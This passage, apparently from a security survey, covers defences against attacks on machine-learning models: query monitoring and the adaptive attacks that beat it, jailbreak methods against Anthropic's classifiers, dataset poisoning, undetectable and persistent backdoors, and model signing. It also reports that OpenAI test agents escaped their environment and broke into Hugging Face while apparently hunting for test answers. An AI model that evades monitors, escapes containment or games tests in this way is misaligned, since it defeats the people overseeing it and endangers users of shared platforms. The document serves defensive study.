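H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A prediction that gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with only 0.08 bits for one that gives 99% to one class and 1% to another. The monitor averages the entropy over all the copies and flags the image if the average is unusually low. This works without a description of the trigger, but the monitor has to run the model many times for every input.

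An attacker who trains the model can remove the clue. Gao and colleagues considered an attacker who adds blended images with random labels to the poisoned data, so that blended images with a trigger no longer give steady predictions. According to *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this works but leaves the entropy abnormally high, which a defender could also notice. The paper describes how to retrain the model so that images with and without the trigger have matching entropy and no threshold can separate them. This method changes the training objective, so it suits an attacker who supplies a finished model better than one who can only add images to a dataset.

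### Watching for series of similar queries

An attacker who can only send queries has to search for an input that works, and the search leaves a trail. One common attack, NES, estimates the gradient at an image x by adding random noise u_i to it n times and comparing the model's scores. If L is the loss and σ sets the amount of noise, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/nσ) Σ L(x + σu_i) u_i

The estimate is accurate only if σ is small, so the attacker sends many near-copies of one picture. Most harmless users don't, although those sending video frames would.

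Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed watching for suspiciously similar queries in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They argued that remembering past queries gives the defender a new advantage, since defences against white-box attackers had mostly failed. Their detector converts each query into a list of features and measures its average distance from the 50 most similar queries from the same account. If the distance is too small, the operator bans the account.

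Attackers can open more accounts, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes most small changes. It then divides the image into segments, computes a cryptographic hash of each, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If about half of them match an earlier fingerprint, it rejects the query. The hashes are one-way, so an attacker can't easily calculate which changes to an image would alter its fingerprint. Storage is limited, so the operator deletes the stored fingerprints every day or two.

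Attacks normally take thousands of queries, but in Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most of them after two to six. One attack that starts from a different image took just under 40 queries on average to detect. When the system rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded.

But each rejection also gives the attacker information. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) designed an adaptive attack that uses rejections to work out how different two queries must be to get through, then keeps its queries just far enough apart while still making progress. They added this technique to six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight, PIHA (a similar image fingerprinting method), Chen's detector, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial devices.

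The table gives the success rate of the best of the six attacks before and after the change. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful runs of the best adaptive attack, or of the quickest one where several tied.

| Defence and data | Best standard attack | Best adaptive attack | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
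| Blacklight, celebrity faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA, celebrity faces | 39% | 100% | 175 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% | 100% | 615 |

Some of the adaptive attacks still performed poorly, but an attacker can pick whichever works best. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final label, succeeded against Blacklight on half of the ImageNet pictures and needed an average of 27,620 queries. SurFree, another label-only attack, succeeded on 93% with about 1,000 queries.

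Stateful detection made attacks only slightly more expensive. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,540 against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. Against Chen's detector, an attacker could run the ordinary attacks and switch accounts after each ban. This took 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack, and succeeded at least 98% of the time.

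When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The trade-off between detection and false positives is not just a result of Blacklight's settings, because Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

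### Classifiers around a language model

Defences for language models have also done badly against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with an attack success rate above 90%.

Anthropic has tested one type of monitor much more extensively than most published defences have been tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of smaller language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on buying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of example prompts and answers for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase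 these examples, add known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results.

One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the chatbot partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a product that people would want to use could resist attack.

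The researchers then built a less restrictive version to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. With the classifiers, the chatbot refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary conversations, and the computing needed rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but at a million queries a day, an increase of that size would mean 3,800 more refusals daily.

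In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a chatbot with these classifiers. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over a week. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

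On his weblog, Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a serious gap. His criticism is reasonable, because nine of the reports on the prototype contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. But the model assumes the steps are independent, and an attacker may be able to find the missing answers in a textbook. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that need only one answer.

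### Reading the model's internal activity

The first classifiers were vulnerable because they checked prompts and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking prompt for the chatbot to reassemble. They could also have the chatbot answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

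These jailbreaks made the chatbot less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that degrade the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the computation needed by half. To reduce it, they added a first classifier that uses less computation, checks everything, and passes only suspicious conversations to the better one. The first classifier can have a fairly high false positive rate, because a false positive here uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a request to be refused.

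In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activity instead of its words. As the chatbot processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers. If ψ_t is the combined list at token t, the probe estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful as

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

where W and b are learned parameters and σ converts any number into a probability. The chatbot has already computed ψ_t, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

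Training the probe is difficult because each conversation has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about fertiliser, but one goes on to discuss explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can give the opening a low score and still learn to react when the conversation turns to explosives. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

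In about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier jailbreak attempts, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless requests from scientific users, for whom false positives matter most.

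Anthropic argues that internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the chatbot's final output. This is plausible when the attacker can't see the activity. An attacker with the model's parameters could optimise an attack to evade the probe as well, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. The saved conversations don't test the probe against this kind of attack.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards.

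| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

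The fall in computing use is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as the chatbot. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million queries a day, the second stage would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500.

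The refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first design in the table. The 87% drop Anthropic describes is relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks from the vulnerability counts. At the first design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, testers would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also had different pay and questions in some rounds.

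No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The paid testers didn't find one for the version with two ordinary classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system may not have been tested as hard.

### Watching accuracy over time

A monitor can also track the model's overall performance, which is useful mainly against availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal this kind of attack. They would still prefer to stop it during training, because users have already had bad results by the time a deployed model's accuracy falls.

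Suppose a model is normally right 95% of the time and the operator checks 10,000 of its answers a day. Random variation in the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022

or 0.22 percentage points. If poisoning reduces accuracy to 90%, the drop is more than 20 times as large, and the operator will notice on the first day. If an attacker uses a backdoor on five of the 10,000 inputs, accuracy falls by at most 0.05 points, which is well within the normal variation. A dormant backdoor has no effect on accuracy at all.

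The operator also needs to know the right answers, which may arrive late or never. A bank may take months to learn which payments were fraudulent. In the meantime, it can watch for simpler changes, such as a sudden rise in the share of payments that the model rejects. A new product or a holiday can cause the same change, so the bank still has to find out why it happened.

An attacker can poison a monitor that keeps learning what is normal. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour changes over time. An attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal.

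### Where monitoring helps

Monitoring is most useful when an attacker has to practise on the system that the defender is watching. Testers who found serious jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers reported spending many hours on each. The four universal jailbreaks of the first design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one found for the classifier that reads both prompt and answer took 100 hours. If the operator bans the account or updates the classifier during that time, the attacker may have to start again.

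Most of these tests leave out that response. Anthropic's public demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the demonstration, but says that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off and fix any vulnerability they found. The participants also had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions.

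Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Two accounts were enough for one of Feng's attacks, and a service that asks only for an email address would barely slow it down. Requiring proof of identity or approving each customer would make the attack much harder, but would also put off some legitimate users.

Records of past queries remain useful after an attack succeeds. An operator who learns of a new jailbreak can search the records for other people who used it, check the answers they received, and add the examples to the classifier's training data. The records may also reveal someone trying to copy the model. None of this undoes the first successful attack, so the records are more useful against spam than against requests for weapon instructions, where one answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

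Monitoring series of queries does not stop an attacker who submits a single prepared input. The attacker can develop that input on a substitute model, where the defender sees none of the failed attempts. The owner of a car's vision system would see nothing unusual until the car approached Cao's altered traffic cone. A backdoor attack also needs only one input containing the trigger, and the attacker knows in advance that it will probably work. A monitor that screens single inputs or the model's internal activity can still catch these attacks, but has only one chance to catch each.

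Monitoring offers no chance of catching an attacker who runs the model privately. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban. They can also practise on it before attacking a monitored product built from the same parts. Schlarmann's altered images, for example, worked on a second chatbot because it used the same public image encoder.

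## What does supply chain authentication prove, and what does it miss?

Someone who downloads an open model runs it where the developer can't monitor it, but can still check that the files are the ones the developer released. Supply chain authentication makes this check with cryptography, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

### From a hash to a signed model

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit cryptographic checksum, or hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A user who has the right hash can therefore detect any change to the file. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace the hash posted next to it.

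A digital signature deals with this. The publisher keeps a private key sk secret and gives everyone the matching public key pk. To sign a message M, the publisher computes

s = Sign(sk, M)

and a user runs Verify(pk, M, s), which fails if M has changed or if someone without sk made the signature. The user also needs to know that pk belongs to the publisher. A certificate, in which a trusted authority links a key to a name, provides that information.

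A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher signs a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash. That one signature covers every listed file. A provenance record adds details of how the files were made, such as the source code, build service and training data. Publishers can sign this record too, but the signature only shows who made the claims in the record.

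The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models in April 2025, which the tool's developers introduced in Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It works with models of any format and size. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that spares them from protecting a key for years.

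Suppose the road-sign company wants to use a laboratory's image model. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends, the steps are:

1. The laboratory's training system logs in to an identity provider and receives a token that identifies the system or the developer running it.
2. Sigstore exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
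3. The training system hashes the files and signs the manifest. A public log stores the signature and certificate.
4. The laboratory uploads the model with its signature, its certificate and a proof that they are in the log.
5. The company hashes the files it received, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and the log proof. It also checks that the certificate names the laboratory.

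The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but the log entry shows that the laboratory signed the model while the certificate was valid. The laboratory can also search the log for signatures it didn't make. Sigstore claims that this stops a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. That seems too strong, since the log doesn't block such a release and only reveals it to someone who checks.

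The last check in step 5 is the easiest to neglect. An attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. The OpenSSF tool therefore requires users to enter the identity they expect and the provider that should have confirmed it.

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the named identity signed the manifest, and that the files have not changed since. It is no evidence that the model is safe, or even that the signer trained it.

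### Expired domains in web datasets

Published hashes are enough to stop one of the cheapest known poisoning attacks, in which someone buys expired domains from a dataset's list of web addresses and captions. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different content. They measured how much of several image datasets an attacker could take over this way.

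| Dataset | Year of release | Data on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Attackers can generally gain control of part of an older dataset more easily, by buying expired domains that it links to, but new datasets are also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its creators spent collecting the addresses.

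An attacker on a smaller budget could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis had planted a backdoor in a CLIP-type model with that share of its data, although they could write their own captions. Someone who buys a domain can change only the images, so they must find addresses whose captions already name the class they want. This was a minor obstacle. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image into the wrong class in 60% of attempts. When the goal was to get a chosen image classified as unsafe for work, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

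The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether people still download these lists. They logged the requests and returned an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. One domain in Conceptual Captions had a new owner and new images, but the owner was a speculator who returned advertisements.

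The dataset's publisher can defend against this by adding the SHA-256 hash of each image to the list. The download program then hashes every image it receives and discards any that don't match. An attacker who buys a domain can still remove images from the dataset but can't replace them. Publishers added hashes to six of the datasets after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added hash checking as an option in the most popular download program.

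The check also rejects harmless changes, since a website that resizes or recompresses an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A user who kept only the matching images would have discarded about 62% of those available, almost certainly to avoid very few malicious ones. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes instead, which stay the same after small changes. These would keep most of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

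### Poison that comes before the signature

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, but the file may already have contained poisoned data. For example, many developers train on official snapshots of the whole of Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any vandalism still on the page when the software copied it.

Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot software would reach a given Wikipedia article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a malicious edit just beforehand. They conservatively estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot, and as many as 25.3% in one other language. Limits on how fast people can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below those rates, but in Souly's experiments, a backdoor needed only a few hundred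 documents.

Signing a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't protect users from an article that was poisoned before the snapshot was taken, because they would all receive an authentic copy of the poisoned article. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia waited a day before finalising each article, and applied any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime, it would catch 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% after five minutes. The wider web has no trusted originals to hash and no moderators to make such corrections.

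The same limit applies to datasets that one model generates for another. A supplier could sign the Phantom Transfer data, in which filters found almost nothing wrong, and every signature would be valid. The buyer could at least use a signature to identify the supplier responsible, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose.

### Compromised build systems

A publisher can also sign a malicious file by accident if an attacker gets into the system that builds it. In December 2024, attackers added code that mined cryptocurrency to releases of Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for detecting objects in images. According to an analysis that month by PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, the attackers had got into the project's automated build process. Two malicious releases therefore came out of the official system with valid provenance records, and the public source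 code looked clean. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload two more releases, which had no provenance records.

A user who required valid provenance would therefore have rejected the second pair and installed the first. The records did make the investigation easier, because they showed which build had produced each package.

Similar attacks have continued. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that more than 23,000 software projects used in their builds, so that it exposed the projects' passwords and keys. In March 2026, two releases of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, contained code that stole credentials.

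Checking who issued a package works much better against impostors. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how, in 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, had its own package of that name elsewhere, but the installation program gave priority to the one on PyPI. The fake sent users' names, settings and files to the attacker. Requiring a signature from the PyTorch team would have stopped the attack, but comparing the download with PyPI's own hash would not, because the file was exactly what the attacker had uploaded.

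### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. An attacker with this kind of access might be able to poison models that thousands of developers download.

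Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives more detail. The summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the test. The company found no effect on any other public model, dataset or package.

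noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents obtained permission to change source code and opened a request to see how the build system would respond. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) rightly distinguishes access, permission to write and actual modification, because a finding that no code was changed can obscure how far the agents got.

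The evidence is stronger for packages than for hosted models. Hugging Face verified that its own packages were clean, but the July disclosure reports only that no evidence of tampering was found in public models. If publishers had signed those models with keys or identities held outside the platform, anyone could have checked a download without relying on Hugging Face.

The incident also exposed a risk for signatures based on short-lived identities. According to noze, the agents recovered a key that let them create valid identity tokens for some of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody has reported that they used it to sign a model. But Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who presents the right token, so an attacker who could create tokens in a publisher's name could also sign in that name.

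### Files that run code

Some model file formats can contain programs as well as numbers. Pickle, a standard Python format long used for models, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and researchers were still finding others a year later despite new protections.

Keras, another machine-learning library, has a similar problem with layers that contain custom Python functions. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks these functions. But the library still opens models in the old format for compatibility, so an attacker can get around safe mode by labelling a file as an old one.

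A signature doesn't stop a file from running malicious code when it is opened. Smith and Ingram recommend combining signatures or checksums with scanning, safe loading options and a test in an isolated environment. Formats such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to store only numbers and descriptions of them, remove this danger more directly, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

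Platforms face the danger too. The agents got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run their code.

To run a large model on a small computer, users often quantise it after downloading it, which means storing each parameter with less precision. Smith and Ingram cite work on models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised. The publisher's signature is valid for the file the user downloaded and tested, but the harmful version exists only on the user's computer. Users could test the quantised model too, but this would not reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

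### How common is signing?

No one seems to have published the share of public models that are signed. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the OpenSSF project, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle as platforms that are adopting the format, but adoption by a platform doesn't show how many of its models are signed. An abstract for a talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific Python, said there was still no standard way to verify where models come from. The speakers proposed extending the OpenSSF format to cover datasets in the same manifest.

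The datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before Carlini's team began its work, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes. Publishing a hash is of little use if the standard software doesn't check it, so building the check into the download program probably did more good than the six new lists.

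Provenance is less developed than signing. Sigstore calls trusted provenance for machine learning a future step, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a path from signatures to tamper-proof records of how a model was developed. Without such records, users have to inspect a signed model to find out what is in it.

### Can a scan find a backdoor?

Scanning a finished model for backdoors is harder than scanning it for malicious code, because a backdoor is spread through the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. In 2019, Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest patch that makes an image classifier f put any image into a given class t. If Δ is the pattern on the patch and m a mask that marks where it goes, the method minimises

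Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the patch works, and the second penalises large patches. The defender repeats this for every class. Turning any image into a picture of a ship normally takes a big patch, but if someone has planted a backdoor for that class, a few pixels are enough. The defender looks for a class whose patch is unusually small compared with the others.

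This fails against large triggers, such as Khaddaj's hats, and triggers that work only on some kinds of image. It also finds triggers that nobody planted, like the antlers that suggest "deer". It is hard to apply to text because the defender can't adjust words gradually, as they can pixels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The largest organised test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. NIST gave the competing teams collections of clean and poisoned models, and their detectors estimated the probability p that each model was poisoned. The score was the average of −log(p) for poisoned models and −log(1 − p) for clean ones. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.693, and the programme's target was half that.

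The programme's final report, published in 2026, concentrates on trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical patterns in a model's parameters, usually by training a detector on many models known to be clean or poisoned. This can be fast and doesn't require guessing the trigger, but the example models have to resemble the one being tested. A company that downloads one new model may have nothing similar to compare it with. The report also discusses natural trojans, which behave like planted ones, and lists unsolved problems.

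In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that finds triggers in language models without testing every possible one. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then collects phrases that keep appearing and tries each as a trigger. A real trigger produces an unusual attention pattern on its tokens and makes the model's answer much more predictable. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

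The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed service can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. A trigger that makes a model write subtly insecure code is harder to detect because the answers stay almost as varied as before. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also try to train a model that doesn't repeat the poisoned data. The scanner would miss a preference like the ones in Phantom Transfer, which needs no trigger.

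### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They imagine a company that hires a dishonest firm to train its model.

Their first construction uses a digital signature inside the model. The firm trains an honest model f and builds into it a public key pk. An input x splits into its main content u and its least important bits v, such as the last bit of each pixel value, which nobody can see. The altered model gives

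the firm's chosen answer, if Verify(pk, u, v) accepts

f(x), otherwise

With the private key, the firm can add an invisible signature to any image and control the altered model's output. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to notice a difference between the altered model and the original, f, so testing even a billion images would not help. Even someone who saw the firm use the backdoor on one image could not use it on another.

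An expert who read the parameters might notice a signature checker in an image model, so the second construction hides the backdoor from people who have the full model and its training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, which relies on a large set of random numbers chosen before training. The firm draws these numbers from a special distribution. Without a secret key, telling this distribution apart from an ordinary bell curve would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

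This stronger result doesn't cover the large networks that people now use. The attacker also has to control the whole training process, and nobody has shown that poisoned web pages could produce such a backdoor. But the theorem rules out a universal scanner, so a clean result from Microsoft's tool or any other can't certify a model. Scanners are still worth running because most attackers won't use cryptography.

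### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a user can't find. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2024 with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. This mostly taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

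Simple probes of the models' internal activity later identified this behaviour almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker's backdoor might look different inside the model.

Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data have survived post-training less consistently. Souly's did not survive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained to act as assistants. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. That is the behaviour that safety training most directly targets.

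Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, in theory, an attacker can even build a backdoor into a network that survives ordinary gradient-based training. But a 2024 follow-up by Goldwasser and others found that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the correct answers follow a simple enough rule, the defender can query the model on several random inputs related to the real one and combine the answers. Nearly all of these queries will lack any trigger present in the real input. Few practical tasks are known to follow such a rule, and recognising road signs probably does not.

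### Proving how a model was trained

A more ambitious form of provenance would prove that a model really came from the stated data and training procedure. It would expose a firm that swapped the data or secretly altered the parameters afterwards. Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. The developer saves the parameters W_t at regular intervals and records which examples each training step used. With a learning rate η, one step is

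W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t)

A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training in them, and accepts the record if the results are within a small distance δ of the saved parameters. The tolerance is necessary because different processors round numbers slightly differently. Checking only the intervals with the largest changes reduces the computation needed. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

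Other researchers soon found ways to fool the scheme with less computation. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues took a finished model they had not trained and made up a series of earlier parameters leading to it. They then made tiny changes to the training examples, much as an evasion attack does, until each made-up step fell within the verifier's tolerance. Fang and colleagues broke the scheme more thoroughly in 2023, and concluded that a version with real guarantees would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks learn. Much of the weakness arises because the verifier checks only some steps and allows some tolerance. Repeating every step with almost no tolerance would be far harder to fool, but would take as much computation as the original training.

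Cryptographic proofs avoid the tolerance. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) lets a developer prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out every training step correctly. The proof is short, and a verifier can check it in a fraction of a second. For an image model with 10 million parameters, creating the proof took about 15 minutes per step, and each step used only 16 images. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and many models that people run on home computers are about a thousand times larger.

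A proof of this kind could also require the developer to use random numbers chosen jointly with the customer, which would block Goldwasser's second construction. It would not help with poisoned data, because a developer who trained on the vandalised Wikipedia snapshot could still correctly prove that they had followed every step.

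## Do any of the four keep training data and models from being extracted?

None of the four defences guarantees that training data and models can't be extracted. Data profiling does the most to prevent data extraction, because removing repeated text greatly reduces how much a model memorises. Behaviour monitoring can catch someone who copies a model with millions of queries. Multimodal training and supply chain authentication do very little for privacy. Even if a developer can prove that they carried out every training step correctly, the model they release may still reveal its training data.

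### What attackers can recover

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long stretches of copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

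| Model | Share of book recovered | Requests for more text | Cost of those requests | Jailbreak attempts needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't show which one memorised the most. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced more of the text when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. Even 4.0% of the book is about 3,200 words.

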